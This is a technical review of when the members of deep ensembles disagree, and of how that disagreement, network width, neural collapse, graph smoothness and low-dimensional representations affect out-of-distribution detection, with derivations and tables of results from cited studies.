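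Ensembling and using the larger network also improved predictions on largely the same images. Across images, the two gains had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, about as high as the correlation between two ensembles of matched performance. When Abe and colleagues plotted accuracy on shifted data against accuracy on familiar data, ensembles followed the same trend as single networks. They found no reason to prefer an ensemble to a suitable single network of equal performance, except that such a network can be hard to train.

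Wang and Wang (2025), in *Agree to Disagree*, argue that similar gains do not imply the same mechanism. They trained 3,000 networks, 100 for each combination of dataset, architecture and width. Networks from the same combination gave different probabilities to the correct class of any one image, but over the whole test set these probabilities had almost the same distribution. Two such networks are about equally good but get different images wrong.

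From this, Wang and Wang derive how the Brier score depends on the number of members, $M$. The part of the loss that comes from variation between members shrinks in proportion to $1/M$, so two members remove half of it and five remove 80%. Adding members does not reduce the remaining loss, but a larger network can reduce it by improving each prediction. Their evidence comes from familiar test images, so it does not show that disagreement is a better signal of unfamiliarity than Abe and colleagues found.

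### Forcing members to disagree

In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested whether training an ensemble's members to disagree more improves the ensemble. They used nearly 600 ensembles and four ways of rewarding or penalising disagreement during training. The ensemble's loss equals the members' average loss minus a measure of their disagreement, so rewarding disagreement helps only if it raises that measure by more than it raises the average loss.

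Rewarding disagreement between members improved 73% of 86 small-network ensembles. But for large networks, such as ResNet-18, it made 61% of 134 ensembles worse and had no significant effect on another 29%. On ImageNet, the strongest reward lowered the accuracy of a three-member ensemble from 71.5% to 70.2%. In a separate set of 149 large-network runs, penalising disagreement left 74% of the ensembles as good as before or better.

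Rewarding disagreement hurts large networks because most of their predictions are already confident and correct. If three members each give the correct class a probability of 0.99, the ensemble's cross-entropy is 0.010. The members can disagree substantially only if at least one becomes worse. If one drops to 0.60, the average falls to 0.86 and the loss rises to 0.151. Abe and colleagues confirmed that the reward mostly affected images that an ordinary ensemble would have classified correctly. Small networks make more unconfident or wrong predictions, so disagreement can correct more errors.

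The problem was less severe for classifiers trained with label smoothing, which discourages extreme probabilities. Large regression ensembles could benefit from the reward, because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. These experiments measured prediction quality, including on CIFAR-10.1, but not the detection of unfamiliar classes. They show the harm done by indiscriminate disagreement on the training data, which differs from disagreement confined to unfamiliar inputs.

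### When disagreement does add information

There is a theoretical case for disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Jain and Bates start from the Bayesian definition, the mutual information between an input's label and the model's weights. With a large number $n$ of training examples, they show that for two classes it is approximately

$$I \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{2p(1-p)},$$

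where $p$ is the true probability of one class and $\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)$ is the variance of its estimate. This variance shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, which fits the objection by Li and colleagues that epistemic uncertainty vanishes with enough familiar data while unfamiliar inputs remain.

The denominator also helps explain the ImageNet results. The same variance produces about 25 times as much mutual information at $p = 0.99$ as at $p = 0.5$. Mutual information is therefore much more sensitive to variance when the right answer is nearly certain than when every member gives a probability near 0.5.

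Jain and Bates prove that retraining on randomly reweighted copies of the data gives an asymptotically correct estimate of this quantity. They train a whole ensemble on each reweighted copy, which lets them split the estimate into a part due to the data and a part due to the training seed. For CIFAR-10, they trained 25 ensembles of 25 networks each. The first two columns of results in the table give the typical size of each quantity as a percentage of the seed part, based on the slopes of fitted lines.

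| Dataset | Data part relative to seed part | Deep ensemble relative to seed part | Rank correlation of ensemble and seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11% | 98% | 0.94 |
| ImageNet | 30% | 92% | 0.94 |
| News articles | 37% | 88% | 0.97 |
| Skin lesions | 66% | 84% | 0.95 |

An ordinary deep ensemble thus reproduces the seed part closely, in both size and ranking. It is less accurate on the skin lesions, which had only 900 training images. The proof assumes that the model can represent the true probabilities and that only one setting of the weights does so. Neural networks violate the second assumption, since reordering hidden units leaves the function unchanged. More importantly for detection, even an accurate estimate of epistemic uncertainty may not accurately score how unfamiliar an input is.

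Some recent tests nevertheless support using disagreement. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, found that mutual information was the best of several epistemic measures for OOD detection. Another of the measures, based on zero-one loss, is zero whenever all members choose the same class, however much their confidence differs. The comparison covered only epistemic measures, so it doesn't contradict the finding that average entropy can do better.

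*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, using a five-member ensemble on hospital records with 44 features. The familiar data came from intensive-care patients and the OOD data from newborns. Mutual information, which measures disagreement between members, had an AUROC of 75.2%, compared with 70.1% for the maximum probability. Disagreement did better here, but the result comes from a single trained ensemble, with no estimate of how much it depends on the seeds.

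*Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) also describes mutual information as the more informative score, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. A deep ensemble's average mutual information was 3.2 times as high on the OOD images as on the familiar ones. But a large ratio of averages does not guarantee good separation. In the hospital data, the members' variance had a larger ratio than mutual information (2.72 against 2.32) but a slightly lower AUROC.

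These results are compatible with the failures on ImageNet if the value of disagreement depends on how the members respond to unfamiliar inputs. If an input makes every member uncertain, their average entropy is high enough to flag it. Only disagreement can flag an input on which each member is confident. Such inputs include those far from the training data, where ReLU networks become certain of some class.

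### Larger networks disagree less

Disagreement also depends on the size of the members. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, explains this by first considering an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles. Divide many independently trained networks into groups of $M$, average the predictions within each group, and then measure how much the groups disagree. The total mutual information splits into disagreement between groups and disagreement within them:

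$$I_{\text{total}} = I_{\text{between}} + I_{\text{within}}$$

As $M$ grows, every group's average approaches the average over all possible training runs, so the groups' predictions converge and $I_{\text{between}}$ tends to zero. Suppose that for some image, 60% of training runs give class A a probability of 0.99 and the rest give it 0.01. The standard deviation is then 0.48 across single networks, but only 0.06 across averages of 64 networks, which have a mean of 0.598. Because the groups make nearly the same uncertain prediction, the mutual information between them would miss the image, while the entropy of their average would still flag it.

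Kirsch demonstrated the effect with 24 Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, treating them first as 24 separate members, then as larger and larger groups, up to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, mutual information on SVHN fell and its AUROC slowly declined. Part of the decline may be due to having fewer groups, since two predictions give a poor estimate of disagreement. But in a regression problem where the number of groups stayed at ten, disagreement still fell as each group grew from one network to 64. It also fell in ensembles of random forests, which have no hidden layers.

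Kirsch suggests that summing the contributions of many units in a wide network's layers works like averaging many smaller models. An ensemble of wide networks would then behave like an ensemble of ensembles. To test this, Kirsch trained ten-member ensembles on MNIST and used Fashion-MNIST as the OOD data. Each network had two hidden layers, and Kirsch multiplied the width of both by the same factor.

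| Units in the last hidden layer | Mutual information, digits | Mutual information, clothing | AUROC, mutual information | AUROC, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 82.4% | 83.3% |
| 128 | 0.023 | 0.192 | 84.0% | 84.5% |
| 256 | 0.018 | 0.162 | 84.2% | 84.7% |
| 1,024 | 0.011 | 0.110 | 84.7% | 85.1% |
| 4,096 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 84.8% | 85.1% |

Disagreement on clothing fell by about half, but detection improved slightly because disagreement on digits fell proportionally more, raising the ratio of clothing to digit disagreement from about 6 to 11. Disagreement can therefore shrink and still rank inputs well, but an alarm threshold chosen for the narrow networks would miss many more items of clothing when applied to the wide ones. The effect on ranking may depend on the data, since Kirsch cites earlier experiments in which detection got much worse for similar networks trained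 on CIFAR-10.

Kirsch also tried to recover the implicit ensemble from one wide network. The method learns ten masks, each keeping a different part of the network's weights, while requiring every part to classify the training digits well. The ten parts disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width. When scored by entropy, however, their average was a worse OOD detector than the original network. Because the masks were optimised to differ, the result shows that varied models can be found inside a wide network, but not that the network normally averages them. Kirsch therefore presents implicit ensembling as a hypothesis.

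### Near-total agreement in graph networks

Some architectures produce very little disagreement even at ordinary sizes. A graph neural network makes predictions about connected items, such as roads in a network or atoms in a molecule, by repeatedly combining each item's information with its neighbours'. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, trained ensembles of these networks on eight datasets. In classification, mutual information rarely exceeded a tenth of the maximum entropy $\log K$. In regression, epistemic variance was well below aleatoric variance, whereas in a computer-vision task they cite, it was about five times as large.

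The ensembles brought correspondingly small gains. In classification, they raised the likelihood of the correct labels by less than 1% over a single network, compared with roughly 20% in well-known vision experiments. In regression, the typical gain was about 5%. To find the source of the regression gain, Vieira and colleagues combined the ensemble's average prediction with the variance from one randomly chosen member. On two of the three regression datasets they examined, this kept nearly all of the gain, so the gain came mostly from better point predictions, not better uncertainty estimates. Doubling the ensemble to ten members changed little.

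On a road-traffic dataset, the ensemble's uncertainty estimates failed badly. It predicted speeds more accurately than a baseline that gave every road the same normal distribution, with a typical error of 13.6 against 16.4. But its negative log-likelihood, which penalises unjustified confidence, was 2.39, far worse than the baseline's 1.37 and only slightly better than a single network's 2.51. A Bayesian version of the graph network reached 1.32, so the architecture alone does not rule out useful uncertainty estimates.

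The members had learned nearly the same function with different weights. When Vieira and colleagues averaged the weights into one network, it generally did worse than an individual member.

Vieira and colleagues trace this agreement to smoothness, which they measure by the Dirichlet energy. In its simplest form, this is the sum of squared differences between connected items. Combining information from neighbours tends to give them similar predictions, and training fixes the predictions at the labelled items, so the predictions for items in between have little freedom to vary.

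Take three items in a row, with labels 0 and 1 at the ends and no label in the middle. The lowest possible energy is 0.5, when the middle prediction is 0.5. A member that predicts $0.5 + d$ has energy

$$(0.5+d)^2 + (0.5-d)^2 = 0.5 + 2d^2.$$

If the members' average energy is 0.52, the average of $d^2$ is 0.01, so their predictions for the middle item have a standard deviation of at most 0.1. The general theorem for members that fit the labels exactly has the same form:

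$$V \le \frac{\rho - \mathcal{E}_{\min}}{\lambda}$$

Here $V$ is the total variance between members, $\rho$ is a limit on their average energy, and $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ is the lowest energy that fits the labels. The number $\lambda$ is small when some items are poorly connected to the labelled ones, and is 2 in the example.

The theorem applies to predictions for individual items, not whole graphs, and training does not guarantee a small $\rho$. Still, as the explanation would suggest, the largest gain among the three regression tasks, about 14%, came on a dataset in which neighbours often differ. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) found a small epistemic part outside graphs too, in nearly all the models it tested. The problem was less severe in ensembles, which were also the best OOD detectors.

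### Telling the causes of agreement apart

Neither of these mechanisms requires a low-dimensional representation. The limit on variance in graph networks does not depend on the number of dimensions, and disagreement on MNIST fell as the last hidden layer grew from 32 to 4,096 units. Kirsch did not measure effective dimension, and layer width is only an upper limit on it, but the result shows that agreement between members does not by itself imply a narrow layer.

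When members agree on an unfamiliar input, it is useful to check first whether their prediction is confident, because a detector that uses total entropy will miss the input only if it is. Even confident agreement could have several causes, including smoothness, similar training or a feature that all the encoders learned.

An experiment can show that low dimension causes agreement only if it changes the dimension while keeping other influences as constant as possible. Narrowing the last hidden layer may not do this, because it can also change the network's accuracy, each member's confidence and the amount of averaging across units. In the MNIST experiment, the narrowest networks disagreed most, but these other changes could have hidden a tendency for low dimension to increase agreement.

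## Why would a low-dimensional representation make members agree?

If ensemble members share one low-dimensional representation and differ only in their last layers, they have few directions in which to disagree. This argument does not directly apply to a deep ensemble, because each member learns its own encoder. Members can therefore assign an unfamiliar input to different classes even if each one's last hidden layer has only one unit.

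### Width, effective dimension and shared encoders

The designer of a network chooses a layer's width. The effective dimension, the number of directions in which representations vary appreciably, also depends on the training and the inputs. One way to compute it uses the variances $\lambda_j$ along the principal directions of the representations:

$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

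If a layer with 512 units has a variance of 10 in three directions and 0.001 in the other 509, its effective dimension is about 3.1.

Familiar and OOD inputs can have different effective dimensions in the same layer. In a layer with three units, all representations lie in the same three dimensions, but in a layer with 512 units, an OOD input may have a large component in a direction where training inputs have almost none.

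Some ensembles save computation by training several last layers, or heads, on one shared encoder. Gillis and Trappenberg call it an open question whether varied last layers can recover most of the benefit of a full deep ensemble. They note that these methods miss the uncertainty that arises when separate training runs reach different solutions.

### A toy case with a shared encoder

Suppose that several heads classify inputs into two classes, A and B, using the same fixed encoder. Each head has a weight vector $w$ and gives class A a probability of $1/(1+e^{-w\cdot z})$. For a training input with representation $z_i$, probability $p_i$ for A, and label $y_i$ (1 for A and 0 for B), the gradient of the cross-entropy is

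$$\nabla_w \ell_i = (p_i - y_i)\,z_i.$$

Every gradient is a multiple of a training representation, so gradient descent can change $w$ only within the span of those representations (the set of their weighted sums). The part of $w$ perpendicular to the span keeps its random starting value. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) makes the same argument for linear regression.

The random part affects an OOD input that has a component outside the span, but not a familiar input whose representation lies within it. If the random weights are independent with a variance of 1, and this component has length $t$, the logits have a standard deviation of $t$ across heads. Suppose the learned weights give the input a logit of 4. Every head then gives class A a probability of 98.2% when $t=0$, but the average probability over many heads falls to just over 80% when $t=4$.

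The number of free directions, $f$, determines how much two heads typically differ. Let their weight vectors be $a+r_1$ and $a+r_2$, where $a$ is a learned part of length 3 that both heads share, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are random. The product $r_1\cdot r_2$ is zero on average, and the squared length of each random part is $f$ on average. The angle $\theta$ between the two weight vectors is therefore typically given by

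$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{9}{9+f}.$$

The heads choose different classes for directions in two wedges of the plane that contains both vectors. Each wedge has an angle of $\theta$ degrees, so the heads disagree on a fraction $\theta/180$ of random directions.

| Free directions | Typical angle | Random directions with different classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0% |
| 9 | 60° | 33% |
| 27 | 76° | 42% |
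| 81 | 84° | 47% |

Individual pairs vary around these typical values. With nine free directions, $r_1\cdot r_2$ has a standard deviation of 3, so angles between about 48 and 71 degrees are common even if the vectors' lengths stay fixed. Because real OOD inputs are not random directions, they may lie almost entirely in the span, and then the heads agree on them no matter how many free directions the layer has.

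A low effective dimension on the training data can therefore have opposite effects on whether the heads agree. It leaves many free directions in a wide layer, so the heads can disagree, but a narrow layer that the training data fill has no free directions, so they agree. The heads also agree in a wide layer if OOD inputs stay in the same few directions as familiar ones.

In ordinary training, weight decay reduces the effect of the random weights. It multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step, and no gradient restores the random part. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, the random part shrinks to 37% of its starting length after 20,000 steps. If the learned part stays at length 3, disagreement between members falls from 33% to 16% when there are nine free directions.

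Long training can have a similar effect without weight decay. If the heads can separate the two classes perfectly, lengthening their weight vectors keeps lowering the cross-entropy, so the learned part keeps growing. With nine free directions, doubling the learned part's length to 6 reduces disagreement to 20%. *Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions* (2025) reports a collapse of ensemble diversity during training, which is consistent with both explanations.

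### Directions in which the training data barely vary

In the toy case, the training data either use a direction or don't, but real representations vary a lot in some directions and a little in others. *Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles provide reliable out-of-distribution uncertainty quantification* (De Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues, 2023) derives how disagreement depends on this variation. Its training method makes the ensemble's weights as large as possible while keeping the training loss near a chosen limit.

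The derivation starts with linear regression. Let $s_k^2$ be the average square of feature $k$ in the training data, $\theta_k^*$ its correct weight, and $\sigma_k^2$ the variance of that weight between members. Variation in the weight adds $s_k^2\sigma_k^2$ to the expected training loss. The total added loss may not exceed a budget $B$. De Mathelin and colleagues model the result of training as the solution to

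$$\max_{\sigma^2}\ \sum_k \log\big(\sigma_k^2 + \theta_k^{*2}\big) \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_k s_k^2\sigma_k^2 \le B.$$

At the maximum, every weight that varies must give the same gain for each unit of added loss. This leads to

$$\sigma_k^2 = \max\Big(\frac{c}{s_k^2} - \theta_k^{*2},\; 0\Big),$$

where the constant $c$ is just large enough to use up the budget. The weights thus vary most on features that hardly vary in the training data, because variation there adds little loss. The variance of the prediction for an input $x$ is $\sum_k x_k^2\sigma_k^2$.

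Suppose there are two features with average squares of 1 and 0.01, correct weights of 1 and 0, and a budget of 0.1. The solution puts all the variance on the second weight, so $\sigma_2^2 = 0.1/0.01 = 10$. A typical training input has a second feature of size 0.1, so its prediction variance is 0.1. An OOD input with a second feature of size 1 has a prediction variance of 10, a hundred times as much.

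De Mathelin and colleagues extend the result to networks with several fully connected layers. The prediction variance of these networks has a lower bound that grows when an input strongly activates units that the training data activate only weakly. The extension makes the strong assumption that every layer separately satisfies the conditions of the linear case. They also examined a network with three hidden layers trained on a two-dimensional problem. In its last hidden layer, an OOD point had large components where the training data varied least, and the weights on those components were large.

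The theorem doesn't describe ordinary deep ensembles, because standard training does not reward large weights. A large variance in the outputs also doesn't guarantee uncertain classifications. De Mathelin and colleagues got negative results when they first applied the method to classifiers. They attribute this partly to the softmax, which turns large outputs into high confidence. Large random logits lower an ensemble's average confidence only if they are highest for different classes in different members.

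Jain and Bates found a similar dependence on weakly constrained directions when they analysed Bayesian mutual information. Their formula for large datasets contains the variance

$$\sigma_k^2 = \Big[\nabla_\theta \hat p(x)^{\top}\, \mathcal{I}^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \hat p(x)\Big]_{kk},$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how strongly the data constrain the weights in each direction. For a two-class head on a fixed encoder, $\mathcal{I}$ is the average of $p(1-p)\,zz^{\top}$ over the training distribution. If the average square of the representations is a hundred times smaller in one direction than in another, and the probabilities are similar, the variance of the corresponding weight is about a hundred times larger. The formula fails for a completely unused direction, because $\mathcal{I}$ then has no inverse. In the toy case, only the random starting weights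 determine what happens in such a direction.

### Neural collapse and feature collapse

Long training can give a classifier's representations a low effective dimension, however wide the layer is. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 networks of three architectures on seven image datasets and kept training them well after they classified nearly all the training images correctly.

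Each class's training representations moved closer to their average. The class averages, measured from the overall average, approached the evenly spread arrangement that Pearce and colleagues derived for the class weight vectors. The last layer's weight vectors aligned with these averages, and the networks increasingly chose the class whose average was nearest to an input's representation. Papyan and colleagues call this neural collapse.

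With $K$ classes, this arrangement spans only $K-1$ dimensions. In a fully collapsed ten-class network, the training representations therefore vary in only nine directions, even if the layer has 512 units. With two classes, they all lie on one line. The experiments used balanced classes, no data augmentation, and 300 to 350 passes through the training data, so networks trained in other ways may collapse less.

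As the weights of heads that share an encoder align with the class averages, the random part from the toy case becomes negligible relative to the learned part. Fully collapsed heads would rank the classes identically for every input and could differ only in confidence. The hundreds of unused directions would then contribute nothing to their disagreement.

Neural collapse on training images does not mean that other images collapse too. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the representations of CIFAR-10 test images did not collapse in a ResNet18. These images resemble the training images, so one can't assume that less familiar OOD images collapse. The paper also describes settings in which stronger collapse on training data accompanied worse test performance.

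Feature collapse is different from neural collapse. In feature collapse, the network loses the information that distinguishes an OOD input from a familiar one, so the two get nearly the same representation. This loss causes the feature overlap that Pearce and colleagues measured. Neural collapse does not necessarily cause feature collapse. In a ten-class network with neural collapse, the representation of an OOD image could still fall midway between the class averages or far out in an unused direction. Conversely, a network whose classes remain spread out can still give a handwritten digit the same representation as an ankle boot.

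When feature collapse happens in a shared encoder, no choice of heads can recover the lost information. In a deep ensemble, each member has its own encoder, so one may give the digit the representation of a boot while another gives it the representation of a shirt. We can then detect from the members' disagreement that the digit is out of distribution, which we couldn't detect from either representation alone.

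### Two conditions for a full ensemble to fail

A deep ensemble can be confidently wrong about an OOD input only if its members are all confident and choose the same class. With five members and a 95% threshold on their average, each member must give that class a probability of at least 75%. A narrow last hidden layer does not by itself make the members choose the same class.

A small example shows why. Each input consists of two numbers, $a$ and $b$. In the training data, $b$ is always zero, and the class depends on the sign of $a$. Each member's encoder computes a single number,

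$$z = a + c_m b,$$

and its last layer uses $z$ as the logit of class A. The gradient for $c_m$ is proportional to $b$, which is zero throughout training, so $c_m$ keeps its random starting value.

Suppose $c_m$ is 0.8 in one member and −0.5 in another. For an OOD input with $a=0$ and $b=10$, their logits are 8 and −5, which give class A probabilities of 99.97% and 0.7%, with an average of 50.3%. The members disagree almost completely, even though the last hidden layer has only one unit. If they shared the first member's encoder, both would give class A a probability of 99.97%.

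The free direction in this example is in the input, before the narrow layer. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves a similar result for nonlinear networks. If the training inputs lie in a subspace, training does not change the part of each hidden unit's weights perpendicular to that subspace. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer and fixed output weights. The result suggests looking for free directions in every layer where members differ, including the first.

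Real encoders may disagree less than those in the example, because they learn from the same data with the same architecture and so may learn the same misleading feature. If several encoders all represent a digit as a boot, both conditions hold at any layer width.

Architecture can also make separate encoders behave alike. Vieira and colleagues illustrated this with ensembles trained on a chain of 100 connected points, only some of which had labels. Members that ignored the connections fitted the labeled points but differed freely at the points between them. The differences between graph neural networks were smoother, and deeper graph networks barely disagreed. On larger datasets, members still agreed when the test data changed and errors grew. In those tests, the ensemble raised the likelihood of the correct answers by less than 3% over a single network.

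### Random encoders as a source of disagreement

The toy case keeps the encoder fixed and varies the last layer. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, analyse nearly the reverse case. Each member has its own hidden layer of $D$ random units, which stay fixed while the last layer is trained from zero. Because the last layer starts at zero, it adds no randomness of its own, and members disagree only because their hidden units differ.

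The analysis covers regression with more hidden units than training examples, $D > N$. If the hidden features follow a normal distribution and are suitably independent, the variance between members is

$$\mathrm{Var}[h(x)] = r_\perp^2(x)\,\frac{\|h_\infty\|^2}{D-N-1}.$$

Here $h_\infty$ is the function that an infinitely wide member would learn, and $\|h_\infty\|$ measures its complexity. The factor $r_\perp^2(x)$ measures the part of the input's features that no combination of the training inputs' features can reproduce. It corresponds to the squared length $t^2$ in the toy case. It also equals the uncertainty of a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian model.

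Adding hidden units makes these members agree more. With six training examples, going from 200 units to 2,000 raises the denominator from 193 to 1,993, so the variance falls to about a tenth of its earlier value. But in the toy case, extra width adds free directions for the random last-layer weights. The effect of width on disagreement therefore depends on where the randomness comes from.

Low-dimensional inputs break the assumptions behind the formula. A ReLU unit with two-dimensional inputs and no bias has only two weights. Its outputs on a few training points can determine both weights, and therefore its output on every other input. So the unit's behaviour on a new input is not independent of its behaviour on the training data.

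Dern and colleagues show that the variance then need not be proportional to $r_\perp^2(x)$. In an experiment with six training points and 200 ReLU units, the variance differed substantially from the Gaussian process's uncertainty. This removes one theoretical reason to expect members' disagreement to increase with unfamiliarity, though it doesn't prove that members agree on low-dimensional inputs.

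In Dern and colleagues' model, the variance across members' predictions always equals the expected squared difference between a member and an infinitely wide network. They conclude that disagreement measures how much predictions would change with more capacity, and that it corresponds to a standard kind of uncertainty only under special assumptions.

Networks that train all their layers have both kinds of randomness. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, separate the two in wide networks trained with squared error. If the layers are wide enough, the weights move so little during training that a linear approximation describes the network well. Its prediction after training is then

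$$f(x) = f_0(x) + Q(x)\,\big(Y - f_0(X)\big), \qquad Q(x) = \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1},$$

where $f_0$ is the network before training, and $X$ and $Y$ are the training inputs and labels. The neural tangent kernel $\Theta(x,x')$ is the product of the output's gradients at two inputs. It measures how much a training step on one input changes the prediction for the other.

On a training input, the starting output cancels, leaving the correct label. On other inputs, part of the random starting function $f_0$ remains. For a linear head on a shared encoder, the kernel is $z\cdot z'$, and the remaining part equals the contribution of the random perpendicular weights in the toy case.

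Members with separate encoders also have different kernels, so they extend the same training labels to new inputs differently. Kobayashi and colleagues show that the variance due to the kernels shrinks in proportion to $1/h$ as the layer width $h$ grows. The variance due to the starting functions approaches a limit that is generally above zero. The shrinking variance due to the kernels may be one reason disagreement fell with width in Kirsch's experiments on MNIST, although those networks were not necessarily in the linear regime.

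Kobayashi and colleagues measured what each source contributes by training ensembles with that source removed. They removed the starting functions by subtracting each network's initial output. To remove the differences between kernels, they gave all the members the same starting weights and added the output of a different untrained network to each member. The table gives AUROCs for OOD detection by variance after training on the full datasets, with fully connected networks for MNIST and convolutional ones for CIFAR-10.

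| What differs between members | MNIST against Fashion-MNIST | MNIST against EMNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting function and kernel | 97.4% | 93.0% | 55.7% | 88.4% |
| Kernel only | 92.4% | 87.3% | 55.4% | 79.1% |
| Starting function only | 98.8% | 94.3% | 45.5% | 86.4% |

Removing the differences between kernels improved detection on MNIST but made it worse on CIFAR-10, and on SVHN the result fell below chance. With ensembles of eight Wide ResNets, a much larger architecture, the version with only kernel differences did better on most OOD datasets, although its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was practically unchanged, at 83.1% against 83.0%.

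Different encoders therefore do make members disagree, but more disagreement of this kind does not always help. The proof that the theory's predictions still hold after ordinary training covers only networks with one hidden layer, and it relies on an assumption that experiments support but that has not been proved. The experiments did not vary the effective dimension of the last hidden layer, so they do not test whether a low dimension makes separate encoders agree.

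### How few dimensions crowd the classes

A narrow layer can make the members' confidence more dangerous by leaving too little room between classes. Jiang, Qu and colleagues study how a classifier arranges its class vectors when there are too many classes for all the vectors to be at equal angles to each other (*Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, 2023). They restrict the representations and weight vectors to length 1 and prove which arrangement is best as the softmax temperature approaches zero.

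In two dimensions, the best arrangement of ten class vectors spaces them evenly around a circle, 36 degrees apart. A representation that points exactly along one class vector has a cosine of 1 with that vector and 0.81 with each of its two neighbours, a gap of 0.19. In nine dimensions, ten vectors can be equally separated, with a cosine of −1/9 between any two, so the gap is 1.11.

| Dimensions | Best arrangement of ten classes | Gap in cosine at a class centre |
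|---|---|---|
| 2 | Evenly spaced on a circle | 0.19 |
| 5 | Both ends of five perpendicular axes | 1.00 |
| 9 | All pairs at equal angles | 1.11 |

Five dimensions provide most of the separation possible in nine. More generally, Jiang and colleagues prove that the number of dimensions needed for a given separation grows only logarithmically with the number of classes. So crowding is severe in two dimensions but may be mild in a moderately narrow layer. In their tests with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, accuracy also fell slowly at first as they reduced the representation's dimension.

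An ordinary network does not restrict the lengths of its vectors, so it can compensate for crowding by making them longer. The logits depend on the product $s = \|w\|\,\|z\|$, so a small gap in cosine can still produce a large gap in logits. With ten classes, giving the correct class a probability of 99% at its centre requires $s \approx 6.1$ in nine dimensions but $s \approx 27.7$ in a plane.

These longer vectors also raise the confidence of representations that point elsewhere. In the plane, with $s=27.7$, about 45% of directions give some class a probability above 95%, and 73% do if the representation is twice as long. In nine dimensions, with $s=6.1$, fewer than 6% of directions do. Every direction in the plane is within 18 degrees of a class vector, whereas some directions in nine dimensions are as far as 84 degrees from the nearest one, and the prediction there is very uncertain.

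Crowding makes it easier for each member to be confident about an unfamiliar input, but it doesn't make the members predict the same class. Suppose five separate encoders each placed an OOD input in a random direction in the plane, at the length where 45% of directions give high confidence. The probability that all five are confident in the same class would be only $0.45^5 \times 10^{-4}$, or about two in a million.

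Real encoders may arrange classes more similarly. Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet18 with a two-dimensional representation on cars, trucks, cats and dogs. The four class vectors formed a cross, with the cat and dog vectors next to each other in all five training runs. When they fixed the vectors in advance, accuracy was 89.95% with cats opposite dogs, and 91.90% and 92.13% in the other two arrangements. Training may therefore favour arrangements that keep similar classes together.

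The five runs are weak evidence for this preference, though. Cats and dogs are neighbours in two of the three possible arrangements, so random choices would make them neighbours in all five runs 13% of the time. Even if encoders always arranged their classes identically, they could place an unfamiliar image, such as one of a shoe, near different classes.

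## What do experiments with low-dimensional inputs and representations show?

Several experiments show that deep ensembles can stay confident far from the training data when inputs have only two dimensions, because their members learn nearly the same decision boundary. The networks in these experiments had hidden layers of 20 units or more, so the results do not show what happens when the last hidden layer is narrow. The evidence on narrow last hidden layers is indirect and comes mostly from single networks and from ensemble members that share an encoder.

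### Two moons

Researchers often test uncertainty methods on two moons, an artificial dataset whose two classes form interleaved crescents in the plane. In an early test of ensembles on it, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, used 1,000 points and networks with three layers of 20 units. They trained the members separately and left out weight decay to encourage different solutions. The entropy of the average prediction was high only near a diagonal line between the crescents. The ensemble was certain everywhere else, even far from any training point. The paper reports that the members "generalise in nearly the same way" and attributes this to the data being simple and low-dimensional.

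Two later papers found the same pattern with other settings. Tiulpin and Blaschko (2021), in *Greedy Bayesian Posterior Approximation with Deep Ensembles*, trained 11 members with 128 hidden units on 300 noisier points. Chen, Li and Yang (2022), in *Batch-Ensemble Stochastic Neural Networks for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, scored a four-member ensemble by the highest averaged probability. It was also uncertain only around its decision boundary. Chen and colleagues suggest that the dataset may be too simple for networks to reach different solutions, so the members end up almost identical. This is plausible, but none of these experiments varied the number of input dimensions while keeping the rest of the problem fixed.

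Having only two classes can't by itself explain the agreement. Far from the data, an ensemble's prediction approaches a vote among its members. If 11 members voted independently and chose each class equally often, they would be unanimous only once in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ votes. But the 11 members that Tiulpin and Blaschko trained agreed over most of the plotted area.

Networks with two-dimensional inputs can be trained to disagree far from the data. Tiulpin and Blaschko also trained members one after another and rewarded each for differing from the earlier ones on points scattered well beyond the training data. With a large enough reward, the same kind of network produced an ensemble whose uncertainty grew with distance from the data. These networks still fit the crescents, but ordinary training from different seeds did not produce networks that disagreed this way.

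A wide hidden layer did not prevent the failure. The hidden layer has 128 units, but the input has only two coordinates, so the network maps the plane to a surface in 128-dimensional space, like a folded sheet of paper. At almost every point, the representation can move in at most two independent directions. Its effective dimension over the whole dataset can be higher than two because the folds face different ways.

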